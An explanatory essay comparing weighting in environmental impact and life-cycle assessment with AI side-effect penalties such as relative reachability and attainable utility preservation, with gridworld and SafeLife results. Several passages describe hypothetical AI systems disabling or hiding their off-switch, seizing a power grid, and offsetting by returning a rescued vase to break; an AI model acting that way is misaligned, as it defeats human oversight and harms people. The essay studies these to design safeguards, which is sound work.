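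The points depend even more plainly on judgment, and Ponce attributes them to the development team's value judgments. Dissolved oxygen had 20 points in the draft and 31 in the finished version. Rare and endangered land species got 12 points, while land pests got 14. According to Grebing, the Battelle team regarded its points as preliminary and expected further study to make the weighting less dependent on judgment. It is hard to see what measurement could show that oxygen deserves 31 points and rare species 12, though more research could certainly improve the oxygen curve.

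The points can determine which project wins. Suppose the Bureau is choosing between two dams, and only three parameters change. The points below are Battelle's, but the quality scores are invented.

| Parameter | Points | Quality now | With dam A | With dam B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolved oxygen | 31 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Rare land species | 12 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Employment | 13 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

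Dam A gains 31 × 0.25 = 7.75 points for oxygen, loses 12 × 0.40 = 4.8 for rare species and gains 13 × 0.20 = 2.6 for jobs, a total of +5.55. Dam B gains 13 × 0.30 = 3.9 for jobs and nothing else, so dam A looks better. If a second team of assessors agreed about all of these effects but swapped the points for oxygen and rare species, dam A would score 3 − 12.4 + 2.6 = −6.8, dam B would still score 3.9, and the Bureau should build dam B.

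The Battelle team guarded against this by adding a "red flag" for any parameter whose quality falls sharply. In the ecology category, a fall of more than 10% counts as major. Dam A halves the score for rare species, so it would get a major red flag even with a total of +5.55. The flag prompts readers to check the individual scores behind the total, although someone also had to choose the 10% threshold.

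Ponce argues that assessors should keep the points constant once society has settled them, since otherwise nobody could replicate an assessment. This would also stop a dam's supporters from adjusting the points until the assessment favoured the dam. But a repeatable result need not be neutral, because two teams that use the same points will both favour oxygen over rare species to the same degree.

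Measuring the oxygen in a river and predicting its level after a dam is built are factual steps, even when the prediction is uncertain. Choosing the parameters, deciding what counts as good quality and dividing the points among the parameters require value judgments. Separating the two kinds of step became a topic of its own, and in 1975 William Matthews published a paper called *Objective and Subjective Judgements in Environmental Impact Analysis*.

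### The ban on weighting in life-cycle assessment

The strictest attempt to separate an effect's size from its importance comes from life-cycle assessment, which covers a product's environmental effects from raw materials to waste. A company that makes paper cups might use it to claim that they are better than plastic ones, and its competitors would have good reason to attack the method. The international standard is ISO 14044, which BBSQ, the Bahamian standards body, issued for public comment as *FDBNS 14044:2006* (2006).

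The standard requires assessors to choose impact categories, such as climate change and acidification, sort the product's emissions into them, and convert each category to a common unit. Methane and other greenhouse gases, for example, become kilograms of CO₂-equivalent. Assessors may then apply weighting, which means multiplying the results for different categories by "numerical factors based on value-choices" so that they can be added together. The standard classes weighting as "not scientifically based" because people with different preferences may get different totals from the same results.

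A company therefore may not use weighting in a study that publicly claims its product is better than a competitor's, or just as good. It has to compare the products category by category, and even then it may not base a claim of overall superiority on those results alone. For this reason, NIST, the US standards institute, tells users of its BEES assessment tool to rely on unweighted results for such claims. ISO issued further guidance on weighting in 2022 but declined to recommend any method, again because all of them depend on value choices.

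The ban is good evidence that experts could not agree on a neutral set of weights. However, Pizzol (2016) also mentions commercial and legal concerns, so the ban was not purely a scientific decision.

Unweighted results can settle the comparison if the paper cup does better in every category, because it then wins under any positive weights. But if it does better on climate and worse on water use, someone has to decide which matters more, and the ban moves that judgment from the assessor to the buyer. *Weighting*, by PRé Sustainability, a consultancy that helped to develop a widely used assessment method, points out that people who decide on several criteria apply value judgments even if they never write down a weight.

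Another optional step, normalization, looks more objective. The assessor divides each result by a reference value, such as total emissions in a region, to show whether it is relatively large. This resembles the earlier idea of measuring the chemical plant's gases by the proportional change they cause. Suppose one process emits 10 tonnes of pollutant P and another emits 10 tonnes of pollutant Q, with these invented reference values:

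| Reference area | Total P | Total Q | Share from 10 tonnes of P | Share from 10 tonnes of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 100 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes | 10% | 1% |
| World | 100,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The first process looks ten times worse by the regional figures and ten times better by the global ones. The standard warns that normalization can change the conclusions and suggests trying several reference values.

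### Three outlooks, three sets of results

Banning weights does not remove value judgments from the compulsory steps. Under the standard, assessors should minimise value choices when they select categories and models, and document the ones they make. ReCiPe, a method for converting emissions into impacts, goes further by providing three sets of conversion factors, one for each of three outlooks. It remains in wide use, according to SOSFood (2026), a food research project.

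*ReCiPe 2016 v1.1* (Huijbregts, Steinmann and colleagues, 2017) defines the three outlooks. The individualist considers the short term, counts only undisputed types of impact and is optimistic about technology. The hierarchist follows scientific consensus on time frames and on which impacts are plausible. The egalitarian is the most cautious, using the longest time frame and counting every impact for which data exist. The developers use the outlooks to group choices that tend to go together, and do not claim that they are real types of people.

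The effect of the time horizon is clearest for greenhouse gases. ReCiPe compares the heat that a kilogram of gas traps over T years with the heat that a kilogram of CO₂ traps over the same period:

warming potential = heat trapped by the gas over T years ÷ heat trapped by CO₂ over T years

Methane traps far more heat than CO₂ at first, but it lasts only about 12 years on average. The amount it traps grows in proportion to 1 − e^(−T/12), so it has done about four-fifths of its warming after 20 years and nearly all of it after 100. Much of the CO₂ is still in the air by then, and its total keeps rising. Methane therefore looks less harmful the further ahead the assessor looks. Suppose one product releases 1 kilogram of methane and another releases 50 kilograms of CO₂:

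| Outlook | Time horizon | Methane product (kg CO₂-equivalent) | CO₂ product (kg CO₂-equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | 20 years | 84 | 50 |
| Hierarchist | 100 years | 34 | 50 |
| Egalitarian | 1,000 years | 4.8 | 50 |

The methane product is worse over 20 years and better over 100 or 1,000. The hierarchist figure also includes a climate feedback that the others omit, but the order would be the same without it. The ranking therefore changes before anyone has weighed climate against water or health. All three rows are factually correct, and physics does not determine which time horizon a buyer should use.

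The outlooks also differ in which harms they include. The individualist outlook includes skin cancer from a thinner ozone layer, and the egalitarian outlook adds cataracts. The individualist outlook also leaves out the effects of water use on land ecosystems, which the other two include. Under all three outlooks, none of ReCiPe's 18 categories covers noise or archaeological sites, both of which had points in the Battelle system. ReCiPe measures damage to ecosystems by how many species are lost and for how long, so it gives a species of condor the same weight as a species of beetle.

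These choices greatly affect the results. Under ReCiPe's factors, climate damage from 1,000 tonnes of CO₂ causes the loss of about 0.08 years of healthy life under the individualist perspective, 0.9 under the hierarchist and 13 under the egalitarian. *The influence of value choices in life cycle impact assessment* reports human health damage scores for 756 products. On average, the individualist and hierarchist scores differed by a factor of about 10, and the individualist and egalitarian scores by a factor of about 300.

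Part of that spread comes from different predictions rather than different values. The individualist assumes that future societies will develop well and adapt to a warmer climate, the egalitarian assumes the opposite, and one of them will turn out to be closer to the truth. Huijbregts and colleagues group such uncertainties with the choice of time horizon, so it is hard to tell how much of the spread better forecasts would remove. Even a large spread may leave the ranking of products unchanged, as it would if every product's score rose by the same factor.

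Demand for a single score persisted. SimaPro's help page *Perspectives and weighing approach in ReCiPe method* explains that ReCiPe's developers published no weights for the 2016 version. PRé, which makes the SimaPro assessment software, reused the weights that a panel had supplied for the 2008 version so that users could still get a single score. The default setting combines the hierarchist's conversion factors with the average of the three outlooks' weights.

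Half a century of this work has made the value judgments in an assessment easier to find and dispute. A critic of a dam can find the 12 points for rare species and argue for 30, and a critic of a product study can ask for the 20-year figures. Keeney, a decision analyst, wanted to model each interested party's preferences separately to show exactly where the parties disagree. But none of these methods produced a neutral total. They either used somebody's weights to calculate a total or listed the effects separately.

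### Are equal weights neutral?

An AI developer has to combine the listed effects into one number that a regularizer can subtract from the reward. The obvious way to avoid choosing weights is to record many features of the world and count them all equally.

The Tulsa District of the US Army Corps of Engineers tried something similar when it assessed a proposed lake at Skiatook, Oklahoma. Grebing reproduces its scores for ten options under three objectives. The Corps gave the objectives "equal weight", but it listed 14 entries for the natural environment, 19 for social well-being and 9 for the economy. To stop the longest list from dominating, it multiplied the environmental scores by 1.36 and the economic scores by 2.11. The last column below shows the results without the multipliers, when every entry counts equally.

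| Option | Environment | Social | Economy | Total, equal objectives | Total, equal entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the lake | −5 | +30 | +20 | +65.40 | +45 |
| Buy the flood plain | +8 | +8 | −1 | +16.77 | +15 |
| Build levees | −6 | 0 | +5 | +2.39 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Levees score better than doing nothing if each objective has equal weight, but worse if each entry does. Neither method weights the parameters equally, because the Corps had only 26 and entered some of them under more than one objective. The lake wins under both methods, but if the environment counted four times as much as each of the other objectives, buying the flood plain would win by about 49 points to 45.

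A robot that adds up changes would have the same problem. Suppose its designer records whether a vase is whole and where each of a radio's ten dials is set. One route breaks the vase, which counts as 1 change, and the other turns two dials, which counts as 2. If all changes have equal weight, the robot breaks the vase because that total is smaller. If the designer also records whether the vase holds water and whether the floor is dry, breaking the vase counts as 3 changes, and the robot turns the dials instead, even though the weights are still equal. If a neural network learns the description, training determines how many variables describe each object, so the vase's share of the total is presumably accidental.

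Taking the largest change instead of the sum would prevent double counting, because a second copy of a feature cannot change more than the first. The designer would still have to decide how far a dial must turn to count as much as a broken vase. Dividing each change by its normal range is a form of normalization, and the result depends on whether that range comes from this room or from all rooms.

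Equal weights are a reasonable choice for a designer who doesn't know which features matter, and they are easy to inspect. Anyone who reads the list can object that the radio has ten entries and the vase only one. But equal weights still favour some outcomes over others. If the three parameters for the two dams shared their 56 points equally, dam A would score about 0.9 and dam B 5.6, which is how people who care more about rare species than about oxygen would rank them.

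Weights make no difference when one plan changes less than another in every respect, as the detour round the vase does. They matter at the chemical plant, where one reaction releases more oxygen and the other releases more poison.

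## Does counting lost options avoid value judgments?

A robot can turn a radio's dials back, but it cannot restore a broken vase. Counting changes ignores this difference, so two turned dials count for more than one broken vase unless the designer adjusts the weights. Several AI safety researchers have therefore switched from measuring how much the world changes to measuring what can no longer be done in it. If breaking a vase rules out more options than turning a dial, the number of lost options could serve as the weights, and the designer would not have to choose them.

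The simplest version penalises a system when it cannot return the world to the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, found this too crude because the first irreversible act already incurs the maximum penalty. A robot that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. Some tasks also require an irreversible act. A robot cook has to break eggs to make an omelette, and after that it would get no further penalty for burning down the kitchen.

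### Counting the states that remain reachable

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which looks at every state of the world instead of only the baseline. Suppose a system needs N steps to get from state x to state y. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The state the system is already in has a reachability of 1, a state two steps away has γ², and a state it can never reach has 0. If γ is exactly 1, distance makes no difference and R is the chance of ever getting there. The deviation of the actual state s from the baseline b is the average loss of reachability:

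d(s, b) = (1/n) · Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all n states x. Taking the maximum with zero means that losses count and gains do not.

In a world with five states, small enough to work out by hand, a robot has to get from a start room to a goal room. It can go directly, which takes one step and breaks a vase, or through a corridor, which takes two steps and leaves the vase intact. It can return by either route, but once the vase is broken it uses only the direct one. The baseline is the robot standing in the start room, and γ is 0.9.

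| State x | R from the baseline | R after the corridor | R after the direct route | Loss, corridor | Loss, direct route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start room, vase whole | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Corridor, vase whole | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Goal room, vase whole | 0.81 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Goal room, vase broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Start room, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
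| Average | | | | 0.056 | 0.542 |

The penalty for the direct route is about ten times the penalty for the corridor, although the formula doesn't specify that vases matter. With γ = 1, the corridor has no penalty and the direct route has a penalty of 3/5, because the robot can never again reach three of the five states.

That fraction depends on how the designer divides the world into states. Suppose the designer also records which of ten flower arrangements the vase holds, and the robot can rearrange the flowers. There are now 30 states with a whole vase and 2 with a broken one, so the fraction for breaking the vase is 30/32, or 0.94. If the designer instead records which of ten ways the shards lie, and the robot can push them around, there are 3 states with a whole vase and 20 with a broken one, and the fraction for the same act falls to 3/23, or 0.13.

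Armstrong's bucket raises the same difficulty. The spill may be reversible if the description records only the amount of water, but irreversible if it also records the salts. If the description tracks individual molecules, every spill is irreversible, including those that nobody minds. Krakovna and colleagues accept that people value being able to reach some states much more than others, and they suggest giving each state its own weight, learned from human feedback.

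### Counting the goals that remain attainable

Relative reachability also becomes harder to compute as the world grows, because the designer needs a figure for every pair of states. A world with a million states has a trillion pairs. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced the states with a limited set of auxiliary goals. The system tracks how well it could achieve these goals, without pursuing them, and receives a penalty when one of its actions changes that ability.

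For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the system could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The comparison is with a "no-op", which means doing nothing for one step:

penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) |

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

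Dividing the penalty by the scale removes an arbitrary unit. A goal that awards 10 points for a clean floor leads to the same behaviour as one that awards 1,000, so the choice between them should not affect the penalty. But the division cancels only a factor that all the goals share. If the designer multiplies the points for just one goal by ten, that goal makes up more of both the penalty and the scale, and the system becomes more careful about it than about the rest. Somebody still has to decide how much a point for one goal is worth in points for another.

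The bars in the formula mean that gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage the system from interfering with its off-switch. Suppose the system predicts that somebody will switch it off if it does nothing. Once off, it cannot achieve any goal, so hiding or disabling the switch would greatly improve its prospects for nearly all of them. A penalty on losses alone would be zero, whereas a penalty on any change would be large. The drawback, as Krakovna and colleagues observe, is that the system may also avoid improvements that people want. For example, a robot that repairs a broken machine is penalized because it can then make more widgets.

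The choice of auxiliary goals can change what the system does. Suppose a factory robot has to deliver a part by one of two equally quick routes. It knocks over a tin of paint on one route and jams a conveyor belt on the other. The table gives invented values of Q.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Spill the paint | Jam the belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the floor clean | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Make widgets | 10 | 9 | 2 |
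| Paint the walls | 10 | 1 | 10 |

If the designer picks the first two goals, spilling the paint changes them by 6 and 1, and jamming the belt changes them by 1 and 8. Dividing by the scale of 20 gives penalties of 7/20 = 0.35 for the paint and 9/20 = 0.45 for the belt, so the robot spills the paint. Now the designer replaces "make widgets" with "paint the walls". The penalties become 15/20 = 0.75 and 1/20 = 0.05, so the robot jams the belt. Both sets of goals are reasonable, and neither refers to the task.

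### Leaving room for the next task

Krakovna's team later gave a reason for caring about options at all. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, side effects matter because people may want the system to do something else afterwards in the same place. If the robot breaks the vase, nobody can later ask it to put flowers in it. The system therefore receives a bonus, which in simplified form is

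bonus(s) = β · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Here Vᵢ(s) is how well the system could do future task i starting from state s, F(i) is the probability that i is the next task, and β sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one. Each task is to reach one particular state, and F gives every state the same probability. The older idea of rewarding reversibility is a special case, in which the only possible next task is to put everything back as it was.

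On its own, the bonus gives the system a reason to stop other people from using things up. Once a customer eats a plate of sushi, every future task involving that sushi is impossible, so the system takes the plate away before the customer can eat it. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by giving credit for a future task only to the extent that it would also have been achievable by default. If a goal state is n steps from the actual state and m steps from the default one, the system gets credit for the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ. Relative reachability would penalize it by max(0, γᵐ − γⁿ), which equals γᵐ minus the credit. The system cannot influence γᵐ, so in a world without chance events the modified bonus and the penalty create identical incentives.

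This replaces the question of what counts as a side effect with the question of what people might want next, which is easier to discuss. But assuming that every state is equally likely to be the next goal is a poor answer. Dust can lie on a floor in far more ways than flowers can be put in a vase, so under this rule most future tasks would be to produce a particular pattern of dust. The rule is simple and impartial, but it doesn't reflect what anyone plans to do. Krakovna and colleagues mention learning F, the distribution of future tasks, from human feedback as a possible next step.

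### Tests in gridworlds

The first experiments took place in gridworlds with a few dozen states. Turner and colleagues built or borrowed five, each containing one mistake for the system to avoid:

- pushing a crate into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it
- bumping into a person who is pacing up and down
- disabling an off-switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, collecting the reward, and putting it back on the belt
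- blocking a pallet that is on its way to somebody

Completing the task earned 1 point, and making the mistake subtracted 2 points that the system never saw. For each trial the team generated 30 auxiliary goals by giving every state a random value between 0 and 1. A system without any impact penalty made three of the five mistakes. A version of attainable utility preservation that could plan nine steps ahead avoided all five. A system using relative reachability disabled the off-switch and put the vase back on the belt, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass too if it used their baseline and penalised gains. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether it is better to count states or goals.

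In the world with the crate, five random goals were enough. If the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve another, Turner and colleagues would have expected to need an enormous number of goals to find one resembling "leave the crate alone". They concluded that these abilities tend to be correlated.

Krakovna and colleagues counted side effects per episode in four other small worlds. In the last two, the system collects coins while boxes block its way. Pushing a box against a wall is quick but can't be undone.

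| Method | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward for reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact calculation | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for reversibility works only in the vase world, where the system can finish its task without doing anything permanent. A coin disappears when the system collects it, so in the coin worlds the system loses this reward whatever it does and has no reason to spare the boxes. Counting many possible tasks solves that problem, but it takes a lot of computation once there are three coins and three boxes. The neural network that replaces the exact calculation fails to prevent about a third of the side effects in that world.

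### One auxiliary goal in SafeLife

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley designed a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), using a game with billions of possible states. Its rules come from Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. A single move can therefore cause changes far away. The player earns reward by building grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. The board also has patterns of green cells, which don't affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the player. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both needed more research before anyone could use them in worlds this large and changeable.

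Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried it with a single auxiliary goal. The system first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the board into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high, and the system spent the next million steps learning to do so. It then trained on the real task for about 3.9 million steps, with a penalty whenever an action changed how well it could pursue the auxiliary goal. They compared it with a system trained without a penalty using PPO, a standard training method.

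| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Turner and colleagues also trained a system with a penalty that grew with every cell that differed from its initial condition. In the three tasks where the board was otherwise still, this system disturbed fewer green cells than the one with the option-based penalty in two tasks, and about as many in the third. But it earned less reward in all three, partly because it was penalized for moving a crate even if it could easily move the crate back. When yellow cells appeared at random, it wandered about and usually earned no reward. So counting options did not always prevent more damage than counting changes, but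 it left the system able to do its tasks.

The explanation that many goals rise and fall together only partly fits these results. If it explained them fully, more auxiliary goals should have helped, as they did in the gridworlds. In SafeLife, systems with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than those with one, and Turner and colleagues could not say why. The goal was also not entirely random, because it relied on a neural network that had learned from the game's own images how the board tends to vary. When the team skipped the network and applied a random formula to a blurred image of the board, side effects fell by 48% in the task with yellow cells but changed little in the other three. The better results therefore depended on what the network had learned.

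Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh also used SafeLife in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, to study what systems do without any impact penalty. They ran each of seven systems through 13,000 episodes of the building task. A score of 0 means the green cells are as they would have been anyway, and 1 means the player destroyed them all.

| System | Training steps | Tasks passed | Side-effect score |
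|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | none | 10% | 0.69 |
| DQN | 5 million | 4% | 0.23 |
| DQN | 30 million | 30% | 0.25 |
| PPO | 5 million | 68% | 0.32 |
| PPO | 30 million | 71% | 0.24 |

DQN is another standard training method. More training made both the DQN and PPO systems better at the task but did not reliably make them safer, so improving competence does not replace the need for a penalty. The PPO systems caused the worst side effects in episodes where they earned a middling reward, perhaps because they had only partly learned the task.

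### What success with random goals shows

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner finds the result with random goals surprising because such goals are "uninformative about the correctly specified reward function". Nobody told the SafeLife system that green cells mattered, either directly or through the auxiliary goal, so the result is evidence for neutrality. Designers would also hope for such a result, because writing a safe reward function may otherwise be very demanding. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which a reward function cannot be safe unless it contains a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. A penalty that works with random goals would provide some of the protection without that information.

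But Wainwright and Eckersley had decided to count disturbing green cells as damage before Turner's team ran its experiment, so they did not design the game to favour the penalty. Still, the experiment shows that a penalty without information about values protected one thing that somebody had chosen to value. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a low side-effect score preserves what people want "by construction", because they define what people want to include the existing green patterns. If the owner of the board had wanted it empty, the same behaviour would have been a failure. People could also disagree about whether a higher score is always worse. A player can cause extra green cells to grow, which may push the score above 1, and Burden and colleagues say that whether this is worse than destroying all the green cells depends partly on "personal moral philosophy".

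The game's designers also chose its features, and someone cares about nearly everything in a game. The choice of features matters a great deal for random goals. Suppose a world has two states, vase whole and vase broken, and each auxiliary goal gives each state a random value between 0 and 1. The highest of n random values is n/(n + 1) on average. With a whole vase the robot can choose the better of two states, worth 2/3 on average, and with a broken vase it has only one, worth 1/2. Breaking the vase therefore lowers the average value the robot can reach by about 0.17.

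Suppose the description also records a thousand patterns of dust, which the robot can arrange as it likes. It can choose from 2,000 states before the vase breaks and from 1,000 afterwards. The average best value falls from 2000/2001 to 1000/1001, a loss of only 0.0005, because almost every random goal now has a very good state in which the vase is broken and the dust is arranged to suit that goal. Relative reachability would give the same answer in both worlds, since the robot loses half of its states each time. With random goals, the irrelevant detail makes the penalty for breaking the vase more than 300 times smaller. A designer could raise λ to compensate, but that would also raise the penalty on everything else.

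Giving every state a random value treats states equally, but the description determines what the states are. In SafeLife, the neural network solved this problem by picking out a pattern in the images, which showed coloured cells because the designers had drawn them. In a real kitchen, somebody would have to keep the dust from outweighing the vase by leaving dust out of the description, sampling fewer goals about it or giving those goals less weight.

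Another limit is that all the harms researchers scored in these games change what the system can do later. A robot might read somebody's diary or frighten a child without losing any of its own options. Burden and colleagues warn that a penalty on irreversible effects may allow a system to repeat a reversible harm indefinitely. Attainable utility preservation is somewhat stricter because it penalizes delays as well as permanent losses, but the penalty is small for anything the system can quickly undo.

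### Does the choice of goals matter for catastrophes?

Turner argued against Shah that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals. If so, a designer may not need to choose the auxiliary goals well. Money, energy and computing power are useful for almost any purpose, so a system that seizes them changes its prospects for nearly every auxiliary goal.

The factory robot illustrates this. Suppose it could also take control of the local power grid, which would raise Q from 10 to 30 for each of the three goals. With either pair of goals, the penalty would be (20 + 20)/20 = 2. The penalties for spilling the paint and jamming the belt ranged from 0.05 to 0.75, and their order depended on the designer's choice of goals, but taking over the grid gets the largest penalty with either pair. Random sampling makes this result more reliable. If nine in ten possible goals would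 benefit from the grid, the chance that none of five independently drawn goals would benefit is one in 100,000.

Turner's formal work defines power as the average value a system could attain across a distribution of goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes power as keeping more future goals attainable. It cautions that the theorems cover distributions of goals, so they support the claim that incentives to gain power are typical but do not prove that every goal creates them. This mostly suits an impact measure, since a designer can use many goals and needs the attainable value to change for only some of them.

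A more serious difficulty is whose power the formula measures. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both take the system's perspective and do not measure what humans can do. A robot that locks a door and keeps the key has lost almost nothing, because it can still go through the door, but everyone else can no longer enter the room. In a worse case, the system that runs the chemical plant releases poison over the town but can still operate the reactors, fill the tanks and switch to another product. Auxiliary goals about production would barely reflect the deaths. Goals about the air outside or the people in the town would reflect them, but the designer has a reason to include those goals only because people matter.

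The argument from power therefore depends on what counts as a catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* defines it through the designer's preferences, using two reference points. The first is how good things would be without the system, and the second is how good they would be in a world whose course had nothing to do with what people want. The closer a system brings the world to the second, the greater the catastrophe, because the system has undone more of what makes the world good for people. Breaking a vase hardly moves the world in that direction. A takeover by a machine with unrelated goals could move it most of the way, and almost any set of auxiliary goals should detect that in advance. Poisoning a town would also move it far, but the system would gain no power by doing so. The choice of auxiliary goals may therefore hardly matter for takeovers, but it can matter as much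 as it did for the paint and the belt when a disaster leaves the system about as capable as before.

### Recent versions that leave the goals open

The hope that any varied set of goals will do has now entered mathematical proofs. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a version of attainable utility preservation in a design for a system that accepts correction and shutdown. The system maximises a weighted sum of five terms. In order of priority, they reward it for waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. Since the system cannot observe everything, the low-impact term compares its beliefs before and after an action:

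low-impact term = −(1/k) · Σ | expected uᵢ before − expected uᵢ after |

Each of the k auxiliary utilities, uᵢ, scores a state of the world between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two, one for a working power supply and one for an intact backup of some files. If an action lowers the system's estimate of the first from 0.9 to 0.6 and does not change the second, the term is −(0.3 + 0)/2 = −0.15.

Nayebi gives examples of possible auxiliary utilities but leaves the choice open, arguing that the proofs do not need a particular set and that diversity is enough to ensure reversibility. The relevant step of the proof shows that a system that never incurs the low-impact penalty scores higher than one that sometimes does, as long as the weight on low impact is large enough compared with the weight on the task. The best policy therefore keeps the penalty at zero. This would still be true if all the auxiliary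 utilities were about the weather on Jupiter, but a zero penalty would then not protect anyone on Earth. Diversity is supposed to rule out such sets, but the theorem does not define it or use it at this step.

The gap is less damaging for Nayebi's design than for one that relied on the impact penalty alone, because Nayebi's design has separate terms for the off-switch and truthfulness. But because of the gap, the proof cannot show whether the choice of goals involves values. For today's language models, Nayebi suggests measuring impact as a distance within the model's internal representation. Training would then determine which differences count.

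*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* takes the opposite approach. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller models that check for safety or excessive scope, so the designer openly chooses what to monitor.

Heitzig and Potham try to stay neutral about goals while measuring the power of people instead of the system's own. In their theory a goal is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The system estimates how likely the person is to attain each goal, with a discount for delay, and combines the estimates:

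power of a person = log₂ Σ Cᶻ

C is the discounted chance of attaining a goal, the sum runs over all the person's possible goals, and z is a number greater than 1. Someone who can choose with certainty among eight goals has log₂ 8 = 3 units of power. The system has no information about what the person wants, and one of the axioms requires power to depend only on the chances, not on which goals they belong to. The robot that locks the door and keeps the key would now lower its own score, because it has reduced what other people can attain.

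This measure still requires some choices. The number z sets how strongly it favors certainty over gambles. With z = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham consider natural, two goals that are certain to be achievable add 2 to the sum, while four goals with even chances add only 4 × 0.25 = 1. If z were barely above 1, the two situations would count almost equally. Heitzig and Potham also need a list of possible goals. The list must cover every state at least once, but a designer could still include a hundred goals about dust for each one about vases. They hope to derive the list from large language models, whose training data contain a great deal about the goals people generally have. That would probably keep goals about dust from dominating the list, but it would rely on information about what people want.

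## Compared with what is an effect measured?

A robot that locks a door and keeps the key has taken options away from people only compared with a world where the door stayed unlocked. A designer who measures impact by counting options instead of changes still has to choose a baseline. With a bad baseline, a penalty meant to protect a vase can give the robot a reason to break it.

### Three baselines for a machine

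The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the system began its task. Another is inaction from the start, the world as it would be now if the system had never done anything. A third is inaction from the previous step, the world as it would be if the system had done nothing instead of its latest action. This third baseline includes the effects of the system's earlier actions.

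Delayed effects complicate the third baseline. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it lands, it would have broken anyway. To address this, designers have the system predict two futures at each step, one in which it takes the action and then stops, and one in which it does nothing. The penalty depends on the difference between these predictions, which researchers call inaction rollouts.

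Krakovna and colleagues compared the three baselines in small simulated worlds. In one, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the system earns 50 points for taking it off. A system with no impact penalty scored 0.98 out of 1. Five of the eight penalties based on inaction from the start made the system take the vase off, collect the points and put the vase back on the belt to break.

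This is offsetting, in which a system cancels an earlier effect to bring the world back towards the baseline. Suppose the vase would have broken at step 5 of a 20-step episode, and the system loses 2 points for every later step in which the vase is whole. Keeping the vase safe loses the system 30 of its 50 points, while putting it back on the belt loses almost none. A higher penalty weight strengthens the incentive to put it back. Two of the eight versions reliably avoided the problem because they counted only permanent losses. The system could always return the vase to the belt, so taking it off incurred no penalty to offset.

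The other two baselines protected the vase. When the baseline is inaction from the previous step, the system is penalized once for lifting the vase off the belt, and after that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe. When the baseline is the starting state, an unbroken vase matches it. But in a world where a belt carries sushi to a customer, the starting-state baseline had the same fault as the unmodified future-task bonus. Systems that used it to measure lost reachability or changes in attainable goals took the sushi away. Both inaction baselines avoided this, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway.

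A later example from Krakovna and colleagues shows a weakness in the third baseline. A robot must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside and break it. Suppose the robot loses 5 points for a broken vase and 1 point for the step it takes to close the door. With inaction from the previous step as the baseline, the robot loses 5 points when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the rollout, and it can't regain them by closing the door. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, so closing the door would only lose the robot another point. With inaction from the start as the baseline, the door would have stayed shut and the vase whole, so the robot loses 5 points if it leaves the door open and only 1 if it closes it.

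If a system takes over from a human driver on a motorway, as Lindner and colleagues suppose, doing nothing leads to a crash. A baseline of inaction from the start therefore means comparing every outcome with a crash. Under a penalty on all change, a safe arrival then counts as a large impact. A penalty on losses alone is small for almost any outcome, since few leave people with fewer options than a crash does. The previous-step baseline has the same problem at every bend. Krakovna's team note that a system driving on a winding road would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the default is always a crash. If the baseline is the starting state, a crash counts as an impact, but so do the car's own progress and every movement of the other cars.

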